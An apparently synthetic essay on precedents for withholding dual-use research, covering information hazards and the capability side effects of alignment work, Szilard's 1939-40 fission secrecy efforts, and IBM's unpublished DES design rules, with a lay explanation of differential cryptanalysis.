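# Precedents for withholding dual-use research, and how far they fit AI alignment

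## What it means to hold back dual-use research, and why alignment raises the question

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. In 1939 and 1940, physicists studying nuclear fission had to decide whether to publish such results. Cryptographers at IBM faced the same decision from 1974, as did influenza researchers in 2011 and 2012. People who work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend or ought to want, now face a similar decision. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train a model to keep to its instructions through a long task. Companies could use the method to make their systems safer, but they could also use it to build stronger systems sooner, because a model that loses track of its instructions is not much use for long tasks.

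### Dual-use research and information hazards

Almost any result has some bad use, so a broad definition of dual-use research excludes very little. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, wrote a broad and a narrow definition in 2007. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its advice on two disputed papers about H5N1 bird flu, quotes both. Under the broad definition, "dual use research" yields "new technologies or information with the potential for both benevolent and malevolent applications". Under the narrow one, "dual use research of concern" is research that one can reasonably expect, on current understanding, to provide "knowledge, products, or technologies that could be directly misapplied by others" in ways that threaten public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment, or materiel (equipment and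 supplies).

The word "directly" is the main reason the narrow definition covers less research. A basic virology finding that might help a weapons programme after ten more years of work would meet the broad definition but probably not the narrow one. The narrow definition also fits the draft alignment paper badly, because a company that reads the paper and builds a stronger model has not misapplied anything.

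Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, introduced a wider term from philosophy, defining an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A few of the hazards the paper lists matter for publication. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be hazardous even without details, since a well-prepared developer may be able to work them out alone. Drawing attention to something already public can also add risk, because an adversary has countless ways to do harm and needs to know which are worth trying.

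Bostrom also notes that merely showing something is possible can prompt others to replicate it. Existence information, the knowledge that something can be done but not how, is hard to keep secret once anyone hears of a success.

Calling a result an information hazard does not imply that anyone should withhold it. Bostrom thinks the best response is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information can far outweigh its harms.

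### Self-censorship and other kinds of secrecy

Self-censorship occurs when researchers, their employers or their journals choose to hold back results that no law requires them to withhold. State classification differs because a government imposes it and can punish people who break it. Trade secrecy is usually voluntary, but its purpose is to protect a firm against competitors. A scientist who keeps a finding private until the paper is ready is also trying to prevent a competitor from claiming it first, and intends to publish.

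An AI company that withholds a training method may fear misuse, want to keep its lead, or both, and outsiders can't tell which from its silence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of practice that recognises information hazards and commercial confidentiality as separate reasons for restriction, but warns that the hazard exception could become "a cover for selective opacity" unless someone specifies who decides and by what criteria. Bostrom similarly notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. For past cases, letters and minutes from the time are therefore better evidence of a safety motive than what the people involved said years later.

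### Alignment and its capability side effect

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a system aligned, as a first approximation, when it tries to do what the people who design or use it want. Because this definition concerns what a system tries to do, a weak system can be aligned and still fail, while a strong one can succeed at something nobody wanted. Capability, by contrast, is the system's skill at reasoning, making decisions and getting ordinary tasks right.

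Safety and capabilities are distinct in principle, but work on one often affects the other. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give the example of a researcher who wants to improve model A's score on some measure of safety. The researcher might produce model B, which scores better on safety but is otherwise no more capable, or model C, which improves on both. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the extra capability in model C a "capabilities externality". A plainer name is "capability side effect", meaning the help that an alignment result gives to building more powerful AI.

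Their examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This can make the model more capable because people prefer smarter models. Another example is truthfulness, since a more truthful model might be more accurate, better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right), or more honest. Greater accuracy is a gain in capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

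The size of the side effect varies, and researchers can measure some of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot the accuracy of image classifiers against their ability to detect anomalies, which are inputs unlike those they were trained on. More accurate classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without a matching gain in accuracy. *Safetywashing* (2024) calls for a similar check across the field, with every new safety evaluation including a measure of how closely its scores track general capabilities. These checks are useful for seeing how a method affects today's models, but a researcher deciding whether to publish also needs to know what a rival could do with the underlying idea in three years, which they do not measure.

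Research that helps people understand a very capable system well enough to control it would probably also help them build one. If so, the results that matter most for alignment will tend to be the ones that also do the most to advance capabilities, and a rule of publishing only harmless results would let through mostly minor work.

Hendrycks and Mazeika are not persuaded by the reply that some gain in capability is necessary because certain safety problems only appear in stronger systems. They argue that many neglected safety problems need no such gain, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. But they do not regard capability as bad in itself. A more capable model may avoid some failures, though it may also do more damage when someone misdirects it.

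### Misuse and general acceleration

Researchers may withhold a result to prevent misuse, in which a hostile party uses the result to do harm. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an "enemy hazard". Alignment methods can be misused because they work for whatever values the operator chooses. *Position* (2026) argues that the methods that stop a model from producing hate speech would serve a malicious actor equally well for censorship and manipulation.

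Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung extend the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would far outdo people at every kind of intellectual work. A would-be dictator would need an aligned AGI, because nobody can carry out a plan with one that doesn't follow its operators' instructions. The two conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though some approaches might not. They think researchers should investigate the tradeoff technique by technique, which seems right.

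The other harm is general acceleration, in which a result speeds up AI development by people who mean no harm. Bostrom's closest category is "development hazard", where progress in a field produces capabilities with bad consequences, whoever the current rivals are. The match is loose, since the category also includes technologies that many different people could abuse. Bostrom's discussion of military research shows how acceleration can hurt even the leading side. If a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new generations faster may not widen its lead, and may just bring both sides sooner to weapons that make war more destructive.

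For AI, the argument depends on research time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if systems replace one another twice as quickly, safety researchers can use each generation for only half as long, so they make less progress before each new level of capability arrives. The paper is about races between developers, not single publications, but it suggests that a researcher should compare the safety knowledge a draft adds with the research time everyone loses if it brings stronger systems forward. A result worth a year of the field's safety work would be well worth publishing if it brought the next generation forward by a week. In any real case both figures are guesses, and much of the disagreement about publishing alignment work is about them.

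Who must not have the result also depends on which harm one fears. If the fear is misuse, it can make sense to share details only with people of good character. That does little to prevent acceleration, because AI companies most need a good alignment method, and their ordinary, well-meant use of it would speed up AI development.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides the most useful framework for publication decisions in AI, but focuses on deliberate misuse. An appendix extends the framework to unintended harm by replacing the attacker with users who are careless or who put other goals above avoiding the risk. This only partly covers the acceleration of AI development, because a careful company can accelerate it too.

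### The range of choices

Researchers can restrict a paper without withholding it entirely. NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* describes restrictions on a paper's content, timing and distribution, which authors can combine. It also holds that any restriction should be a rare exception. The options that follow include two additions to NSABB's, proof without details and a decision not to do the work at all.

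| Choice | What the public gets | Who gets the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everything | There is nothing more to give |
| Delay | Nothing yet, or a notice that a result exists | Everyone, later |
| Redaction | The findings, without the details that would enable harm | Nobody outside the group |
| Controlled access | The findings, without those details | Vetted people with a need for them |
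| Proof without details | Evidence that the result is real | Nobody outside the group |
| Silence | Nothing | Nobody outside the group |
| Not doing the work | Nothing | Nobody, the researchers included |

A delay with an agreed end is an embargo, and NSABB asks for a clearly defined endpoint, such as a change in conditions that lowers the risk. Controlled access needs someone to run it. In 2012 NSABB still described a workable mechanism as a pressing need, and many of the open questions were legal. Publishing proof of a result without the details protects the method but reveals that it exists, so this option suits cases where the method is hard to find even for people who know there is one.

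Many people may already know a paper's results by the time it is written. NSABB lists funding applications, departmental seminars, conference posters and student training among the points at which results get out. That is a reason to think about dual use before starting a project, when researchers can still decide not to do the work.

Navaie's code for alignment research offers four levels: public release, public release with redactions, controlled access and delayed release. Its main addition is a procedure for choosing among them. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and, normally, an outside expert would record who could misuse the material and how much harm they could do, whether redaction or limited access would help, which level applies, and when to review the decision. The members would sign a public log entry, and anyone could contest the restriction. Navaie compares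 this with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on adverse events but not how to synthesise the drug.

### Five questions to ask of any case

Cases of withholding differ so much in their science that it helps to ask the same questions about each. The first three below draw on Shevlane and Dafoe.

1. Who else could find the result? If another group is months away from independent rediscovery, silence buys months. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not excuse a publication on the ground that someone else would publish anyway, and should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". That is good advice for a journal or a professional body. A lone researcher who follows it is betting that others will do the same.

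2. Who could use it for harm? Publication does most for people who are skilled enough to apply a result and not skilled enough to discover it. What the authors release matters here. Code helps the less skilled, a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one, and a deep insight helps the strongest rivals. Where the worry is acceleration, the question extends to people with no ill intent.

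3. What could defenders do with it? The defensive value of a publication depends on whether a fix exists, how many people will look for one, and what it costs to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that openness helps defenders less in AI than in software security. Much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and no software update will change those.

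4. What did the silence itself give away? An adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden thing is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

5. What errors went uncorrected? Other scientists cannot check what they cannot read. They may not check what they can read, either. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny, one person did the coding, and a paper can hardly cite checks that came after it. The finding suggests that outside checks before publication are uncommon in alignment research, and leaves open how often readers find mistakes afterwards.

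## Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1940: Szilard's attempt to stop publication

In the spring of 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to get nuclear physicists in four countries to stop publishing what they learned about splitting uranium. The attempt collapsed within weeks. A second attempt, in the United States in 1940, involved mostly the same people and kept sensitive fission papers out of American journals for the rest of the war.

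### Why the number of neutrons mattered

A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can make it split, which is called fission. If the split releases new neutrons, they can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. But some neutrons escape from the uranium, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) treats this loss as a major problem for anyone trying to build a reactor. For the reaction to keep going, each fission has to cause at least one more on average. If each fission released two neutrons, half of them would have to cause another fission, while with three and a half, 29 per cent would be enough. In January 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction would be impossible if the number was below one.

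### A secret patent and an early proposal

Szilard thought of the chain reaction in London in September 1933, according to the Department of Energy's short biography, *Leo Szilard*. He had fled Germany that spring, and fission would not be discovered for another five years. He applied for a patent in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret, warning of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". The historian Spencer Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that a patent was then the only way a scientist could control how others used his work. Szilard's patent contained little that anybody could have used, because he knew of no element that would sustain the reaction, and his scheme relied partly on heavier forms of the neutron that nobody had shown to exist.

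In 1935 Szilard proposed a broader arrangement to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, in which nuclear physicists would agree to share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected little to come of it, because many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. His patents made them suspect that he was after money, and secrecy in science was entirely alien to them.

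On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin. Szilard cancelled the withdrawal by telegram on 26 January 1939, according to a note to his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*.

### Two ways of being conservative

It was already too late to hide fission itself. Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi announced the discovery at a Washington conference on the day of Szilard's telegram (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). On 27 January John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in his notebook that his group had agreed to keep its own confirmation "rigorously quiet", given what atomic energy might mean internationally. A day later the story was on the front page of a Washington newspaper. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, read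 about it, telegraphed a colleague for details, and saw fission on his own equipment the next day.

Physicists did not yet know whether fission released neutrons, and Szilard, by now in New York, wanted to keep the answer from the Germans. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to raise this with Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

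Szilard said later that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking "all the necessary precautions".

Fermi had a good case. Nobody had yet observed fission releasing neutrons, and he was being careful not to claim more than the evidence supported. Szilard's predictions also had a mixed record, and physicists who ignored his warnings in 1935 lost nothing by it. People who treat every 10 per cent chance of disaster as a certainty will keep much secret unnecessarily.

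Szilard's case depends on comparing the consequences of each mistake. If the physicists kept quiet and no neutrons appeared, they could still publish a few weeks late, but if they published and neutrons did appear, they could not take the result back. That seems the better argument when the decision is whether to publish rather than what to believe. It is weaker, though, because silence might also have meant a permanent loss for the physicists, of credit for a discovery and the money that came with it. The French team later recalled having this worry.

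### The letter of 2 February 1939

Szilard thought Frédéric Joliot in Paris was the other person most likely to look for the neutrons. He became more convinced after a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram in which Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban told a visiting physicist that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard took this to mean that Joliot was working on fission. Joliot soon was, but Weart found that he had not yet started when the physicist left Paris. It is not clear what the telegram was about.

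Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February that neutrons from fission might make a chain reaction possible, and that this could perhaps lead to bombs, which would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of ...". He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication but had not reached a conclusion, and that he would send a cable if they did.

Years later Szilard remembered telling Joliot that there should be no publication if neutrons were found, but his letter contains no such request. He wrote that he was sending it only as a precaution, so that Joliot would understand a cable that might never come. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission but said nothing about secrecy. The French now knew they had a competitor and had every reason to think he would publish. Weeks passed without a cable. Lew Kowarski,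 the third member of the Paris team, recalled that they assumed the idea had been dropped and "simply published."

### The cables of March and April

On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for fission neutrons at Columbia, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000, and detected them in one afternoon. Fermi's group also found them, using a different experimental design. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia.

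A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met Fermi in Washington and pressed him to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and that he would go along with the majority if it was against publishing. He arranged for the journal to be asked to delay the papers indefinitely.

Almost at once they learned that the Paris team had reported in *Nature* that fission released neutrons. Fermi now saw no point in waiting to publish. Szilard replied that the crucial number was still unpublished, and that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot would have to do the same, because Columbia could read his results but he could not read Columbia's. They left the decision to George Pegram, head of the physics department, who took some time to make it.

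While Pegram was thinking, Szilard's friends sent the cable he had promised two months before. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled Halban to ask whether Joliot would delay publication too. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals, so that the date of receipt would prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark, so that work could go on. Today this would be called an embargo with no fixed end, combined with controlled access.

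The group got a surprising number of people to agree:

- Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two prominent British physicists, promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate.
- A team at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers.
- John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined in, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through his office.
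- Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that a fission bomb was possible and doubted even more that physicists could keep important results from military experts.

What the plan still lacked was France.

### Why Joliot refused

Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because the American press had reported the Carnegie team's work on 24 February. The French had misunderstood this work. The Carnegie team had seen a few neutrons that the fragments emit some seconds after a fission, and these do not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled back to explain this and asked again whether the French would delay. Joliot answered, "my opinion is to publish now".

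He and his colleagues had discussed it at length. Weart compiled their many reasons, largely from what they said in later years.

Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. He and his team also thought a bomb was many years off, if anyone ever built one. They were imagining a bomb made with tons of natural uranium, and they were right to doubt that kind. Industrial power seemed much closer. They wanted to develop it, but the money they needed might go elsewhere if another group published first.

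They also doubted that the pact would hold. Nobody had tried a pact like it before, and as far as they could tell, the only people behind it were two Central European refugees loosely attached to Columbia. Weart suggests that they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. Even if every laboratory complied, private copies circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely already understood the importance of chain reactions.

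Finally, a news release of 16 March had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result. So the French had apparently lost credit for something they had found first, and the Americans seemed to be making everything public anyway.

Joliot gave Szilard his reasons in a letter of 19 April. He agreed with the principle of an accord, but said it would have to cover every laboratory likely to take up the question. He added that scientific journals and newspapers had already explained what fission might mean for energy. He wrote that these were his only reasons, and did not mention money or priority. The letter is the earlier source, but a scientist writing to a rival has some reason to leave out his own ambitions, so the later, less flattering account is probably fuller.

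Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the bomb project, gives only the Carnegie publication as Joliot's apparent reason for refusing. That makes the refusal sound like an accident, which it partly was. Szilard could have sent the cable earlier and through someone better known, and someone could have corrected the news release. But the dated submissions did nothing to solve the funding problem, and nobody had an answer to the point about leaks.

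Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish. According to Szilard, the decision rested on another mistake. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they were no longer secret. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep quiet.

### What the French paper set off

On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is.

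Germany responded within days. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, physical chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the War Office on 24 April to suggest that an explosive might be possible. Georg Joos, a physicist in Göttingen, wrote separately to the Reich Ministry of Education, which controlled the universities. By 29 April a conference under Abraham Esau, head of the national bureau of standards, had decided to obtain all the uranium in Germany, and Esau banned the export of uranium compounds. Badash and colleagues note that when war broke out, Germany was the only power with a military office devoted entirely to fission.

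In Britain, George Thomson of Imperial College read the same paper and warned the government. On 26 April the minister in charge of coordinating defence asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to get all the Belgian uranium they could. British interest then faded until Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls revived it in the spring of 1940 with a calculation they did not publish. The French paper may also have encouraged Soviet physicists, though Weart is less sure about this.

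The dates are so close together that the paper clearly determined when the German and British programmes began. It is much less clear that the programmes would have been prevented if the Paris group had withheld its results. Newspapers were already writing about atomic explosions, and in June the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published a review explaining that a chain reaction in uranium could end in a violent explosion. Flügge was reviewing work from around the world, so his article doesn't show what German physicists would have known if everyone else had stopped publishing. But Germany had so many nuclear physicists that they would probably have measured the neutrons themselves before long. Szilard's plan would most likely have delayed the programmes by months. With a war coming in September, that could have mattered, though nobody can say how much.

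### The second attempt

Szilard had not given up by July 1939, when he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not come up yet and that physicists might still set up "a sort of second line of defense". The outbreak of war in September led scientists in France, Germany and Britain to stop publishing on fission, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union carried on much as before.

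That autumn President Roosevelt appointed a small committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard hoped it would do something about secrecy, and he brought Briggs a new argument. He said that physicists who had not yet made a name gave up more by staying silent than famous ones did, and that no one should ask this of them without offering compensation, perhaps a supplement to their university salaries from a special fund. Weart thinks he was responding to objections from younger men at Columbia. The committee did very little about secrecy or compensation. At its meeting in April 1940, the only suggestion came from an admiral attending as an observer, who said the scientists could get together and censor themselves.

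Physicists had already begun to withhold papers, one at a time. In February 1940 Szilard finished a long calculation showing that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would very probably work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor not to print it until further notice.

Weart describes this as a simple act of restraint, but Szilard's own recollections include a threat to publish. He was frustrated that the government was doing nothing, and proposed to publish unless it asked him not to and also took some action. Albert Einstein wrote a letter in March to support him, raising the question of "whether something ought to be done to withhold publication". The letter went on to Roosevelt and helped bring about the April meeting, where the committee asked Szilard to hold the paper back. Szilard was keeping the result secret, but because it was dangerous, he could also use the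 threat of publishing it to seek funding for more research.

In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons. The thesis was already in proof.

Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them, and carbon absorbed very few. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi "really lost his temper". But Pegram, who had decided a year earlier to publish everything, now asked Fermi to keep it secret, and Fermi did. Szilard recalled that secrecy was in place from that point on.

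At the end of May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper he had written for the *Physical Review*. Turner predicted that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, which would itself undergo fission. He had wondered whether to withhold the paper, but thought it too speculative to do any harm. Weart thinks it could have given the Germans an essential clue. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which falsely implied that an official effort was under way, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

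The *Physical Review* of 15 June still carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner had predicted. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not seen any connection with the fission problem, so they had little reason to withhold their result. Szilard could not ask them to, because he did not know about their work.

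Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then proposed a better approach, a censorship committee at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates the proposal to an April meeting, while Weart has Breit acting around the beginning of June. The council set up a committee covering every field of possible military interest and put Breit in charge of the uranium section. He started writing to journal editors without waiting for further authority.

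An editor who had doubts about a paper sent it to Breit, who usually mailed it to members of his group, among them Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner. They decided whether it could be published, and Breit told the editor. Papers judged harmless were published. Sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers, and Breit told the editors that he expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. The arrangement was voluntary, and the government had no part in it. Smyth wrote in 1945 that it was still nominally in effect, though few papers came in because most of the physicists were by then doing war work.

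### Why the second attempt worked

The war was the main reason it was easier to withhold papers in 1940 than in 1939. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "in many respects essentially on a war basis". France was falling as he wrote. Pegram had changed his mind before the committee existed. The war had also ended the foreign competition to publish. An agreement like this fails as soon as one group publishes, and in 1939 the Americans had to worry that physicists in Paris would do so, but by June 1940 they no longer did.

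It also helped that the request now came from a committee of the National Research Council, whose members included several of the country's best-known scientists. American editors who heard from Breit had less reason to question the source of the request than the French had when they turned down a plan from two refugees.

Editors in the first plan held papers only when the authors asked them to, but Breit's system let an editor refer a paper that its author thought harmless. This was the right remedy for the McMillan and Abelson problem, provided the editor noticed the danger. It also meant that somebody who could see all the papers decided on each one.

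The effect of protecting credit is harder to assess. Breit's promise of later publication must have made it easier for authors to agree, but Szilard's 1939 plan had also protected priority, and the French still refused. There is no sign that anyone took up the idea of paying young physicists, and Anderson held back his thesis without such payment. War research soon gave physicists jobs that did not depend on publishing, which may have helped them more than a special fund would have.

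### Did the missing carbon figure mislead Germany?

Weart writes that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if the second attempt had not kept Fermi's carbon figure out of print. German physicists concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to serve as a moderator, so they turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of reactor work in different countries, gives the same account and traces the decision to a measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941. Germany then depended on heavy water from Norway, where Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply.

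Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the German reports and reached a different conclusion. The table gives the figures they discuss for pure carbon. They are in millibarns, which measure how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron, so lower is better.

| Source of the figure | Absorption by carbon (millibarns) |
|---|---|
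| Werner Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940, withheld | 3.0 |
| Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, Heidelberg, January 1941 | 7.5, give or take 1 |
| Repeat of the American measurement, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern calculation | 3.15 |

Another German physicist had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible above 7.8, so Bothe's result was very close to that limit. Physicists calculated the absorption from how far neutrons spread through a block of graphite, the form of carbon they were testing, and the rate at which carbon scatters neutrons. Some of Bothe's error came from the scattering rate, which both he and the Americans took from a 1935 measurement at Columbia. That measurement was about a fifth too low, which raised the calculated absorption by roughly 20 per cent. Fermi's first figure was still almost exactly right, but Park and colleagues think that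 was almost certainly luck, because other errors in the experiment lowered it.

The rest of Bothe's error came from boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. His graphite, the purest Germany made in quantity, contained more boron than any graphite Fermi's group considered. Bothe missed the boron because a colleague had found none in a sample of graphite, and because much of it escaped when he burned the graphite to test the ash. Fermi ran into the same puzzle with the ash that month.

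If the Americans had published their figure of 3.0, Bothe would have known that the problem was in his graphite and not in carbon itself. This is the best argument for Weart's view. But Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron only about three months after Bothe's experiment, without American help. Bothe apparently never heard of it directly, because the army sent reports only to those it thought needed them. German secrecy may have done as much as American secrecy to keep his mistake from being corrected.

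The army knew about the boron. In its February 1942 review, it accepted that Bothe's sample had been impure but still rejected carbon, because making it purer was "practically impossible". The Americans got pure graphite by using an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and a manufacturer working under wartime priority. Germany was short of coke even for steel. Its graphite maker had used imported American petroleum coke, but the imports stopped in January 1940, three months before Fermi's measurement.

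So the missing number probably mattered much less than Weart thought. Publication might have sent German physicists looking for better graphite a year earlier, while the army was still patient. They could conceivably have found a way to get it, but they would still have needed the raw material. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Reed 2025), a review of a recent history, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of the German failure. Katja Grace studied Szilard for MIRI, an institute concerned with risks from AI. MIRI's summary of her study, *New report*, similarly concludes that his secrecy efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project on average across possible outcomes, but may not have made much difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

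Pegram's decision was still not a bad one, since he could not have known about the coke and the secrecy did little harm to the American project. It may have done some harm to the British one. French physicists who had escaped to Britain in 1940 favoured heavy water, and the British followed them and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's number could have changed British minds too.

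### What the silence gave away

By the end of 1939, American physicists had noticed that German papers on fission were becoming scarce. In April 1940 Szilard drafted another letter to Joliot. He mentioned reports that Germany was working on uranium in secret and preventing publication about it, and he asked whether the French had changed their policy.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov later made the same inference about the Americans. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. In the usual account, Flerov searched foreign journals in early 1942 for responses to this discovery and found none. He also found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He took this as a sign that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

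JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog and not much of an authority, calls the lack of an American response one of the foundations of the Soviet belief that America had a bomb project. The blog also offers a more innocent explanation, that the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Germany in 1939. The pact might explain why one paper went unanswered, but not why a whole subject disappeared after physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on it in the first year after its discovery.

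## IBM, the NSA and differential cryptanalysis, 1974 to 1994

In 1975 the US government published every step of a new cipher from IBM. IBM withheld the reasons for the design because they would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a method of attack that its team knew by 1974 and that other researchers first published in 1990. Outsiders noticed the omission, as Flerov had noticed the missing fission papers. Flerov had correctly guessed the reason, but many critics of the cipher suspected that the government had weakened it, when the unpublished design rules had made it stronger.

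### The cipher

A block cipher encrypts text in pieces of a fixed size, using a secret key that the sender and receiver share. IBM's cipher, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), works on 64 bits at a time. Its key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶ (about 72 million billion) possible keys.

DES scrambles each block in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with bits from the key using XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The round then scrambles the result and uses it to change the other half, after which the halves swap roles.

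The most important part of each round is a set of eight S-boxes, or substitution boxes, which are fixed tables that each replace six bits with four. Everything else in DES is linear, meaning each output bit is an XOR of certain input bits. If the S-boxes were linear too, anyone with a few messages and their encrypted versions could find the key by solving simultaneous equations. The strength of DES therefore depends heavily on the numbers its designers put in the tables.

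### Following the difference between two messages

Don Coppersmith helped design the S-boxes at IBM. In 1994 he finally published the design rules and explained the attack they guarded against, in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

The attacker needs a machine that holds the secret key and will encrypt any message the attacker chooses. The attacker can't follow a single message through DES, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box, so the attacker encrypts two messages and follows the difference between them. For example, 101 and 110 differ by 011. XORing both with the key bits 010 gives 111 and 100, which still differ by 011. The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box without knowing the inputs.

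The difference between two S-box outputs depends on the actual inputs, but some output differences are more likely than others. In Coppersmith's example, the two inputs differ by 110100. There are 32 pairs of inputs with that difference, and 16 conceivable output differences. In an even table, each output difference would occur for two pairs. In the real table, eight never occur, and one, 0010, occurs for eight pairs.

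An attacker who predicts 0010 will therefore be right a quarter of the time. That prediction implies a likely difference at the start of the next round, where the attacker predicts again, and so on through the cipher. The chance that every prediction is right is roughly the product of the separate chances, so it is tiny. The attacker cannot check the intermediate predictions, but can compare the two encrypted messages at the end. If they differ in the predicted way, all the predictions were probably right.

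The attacker can then narrow down the key. The eight pairs in the example contain 16 inputs, so the input to the S-box must have been one of those 16, out of 64 possible. Each input is an XOR of message bits and key bits. Where the attacker can work out the message bits, as in the last round, only 16 values remain for the six key bits. More pairs of messages shorten the list.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who published the attack on DES, estimated that it would take about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, against 2⁵⁶ trials to test every key. Coppersmith reasonably thought this comparison misleading, because attackers can test keys on their own computers but have to get the target's machine to encrypt the chosen messages. A machine that encrypted a million messages a second would need about four and a half years to get through them, and its owner would probably notice the attack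 in that time.

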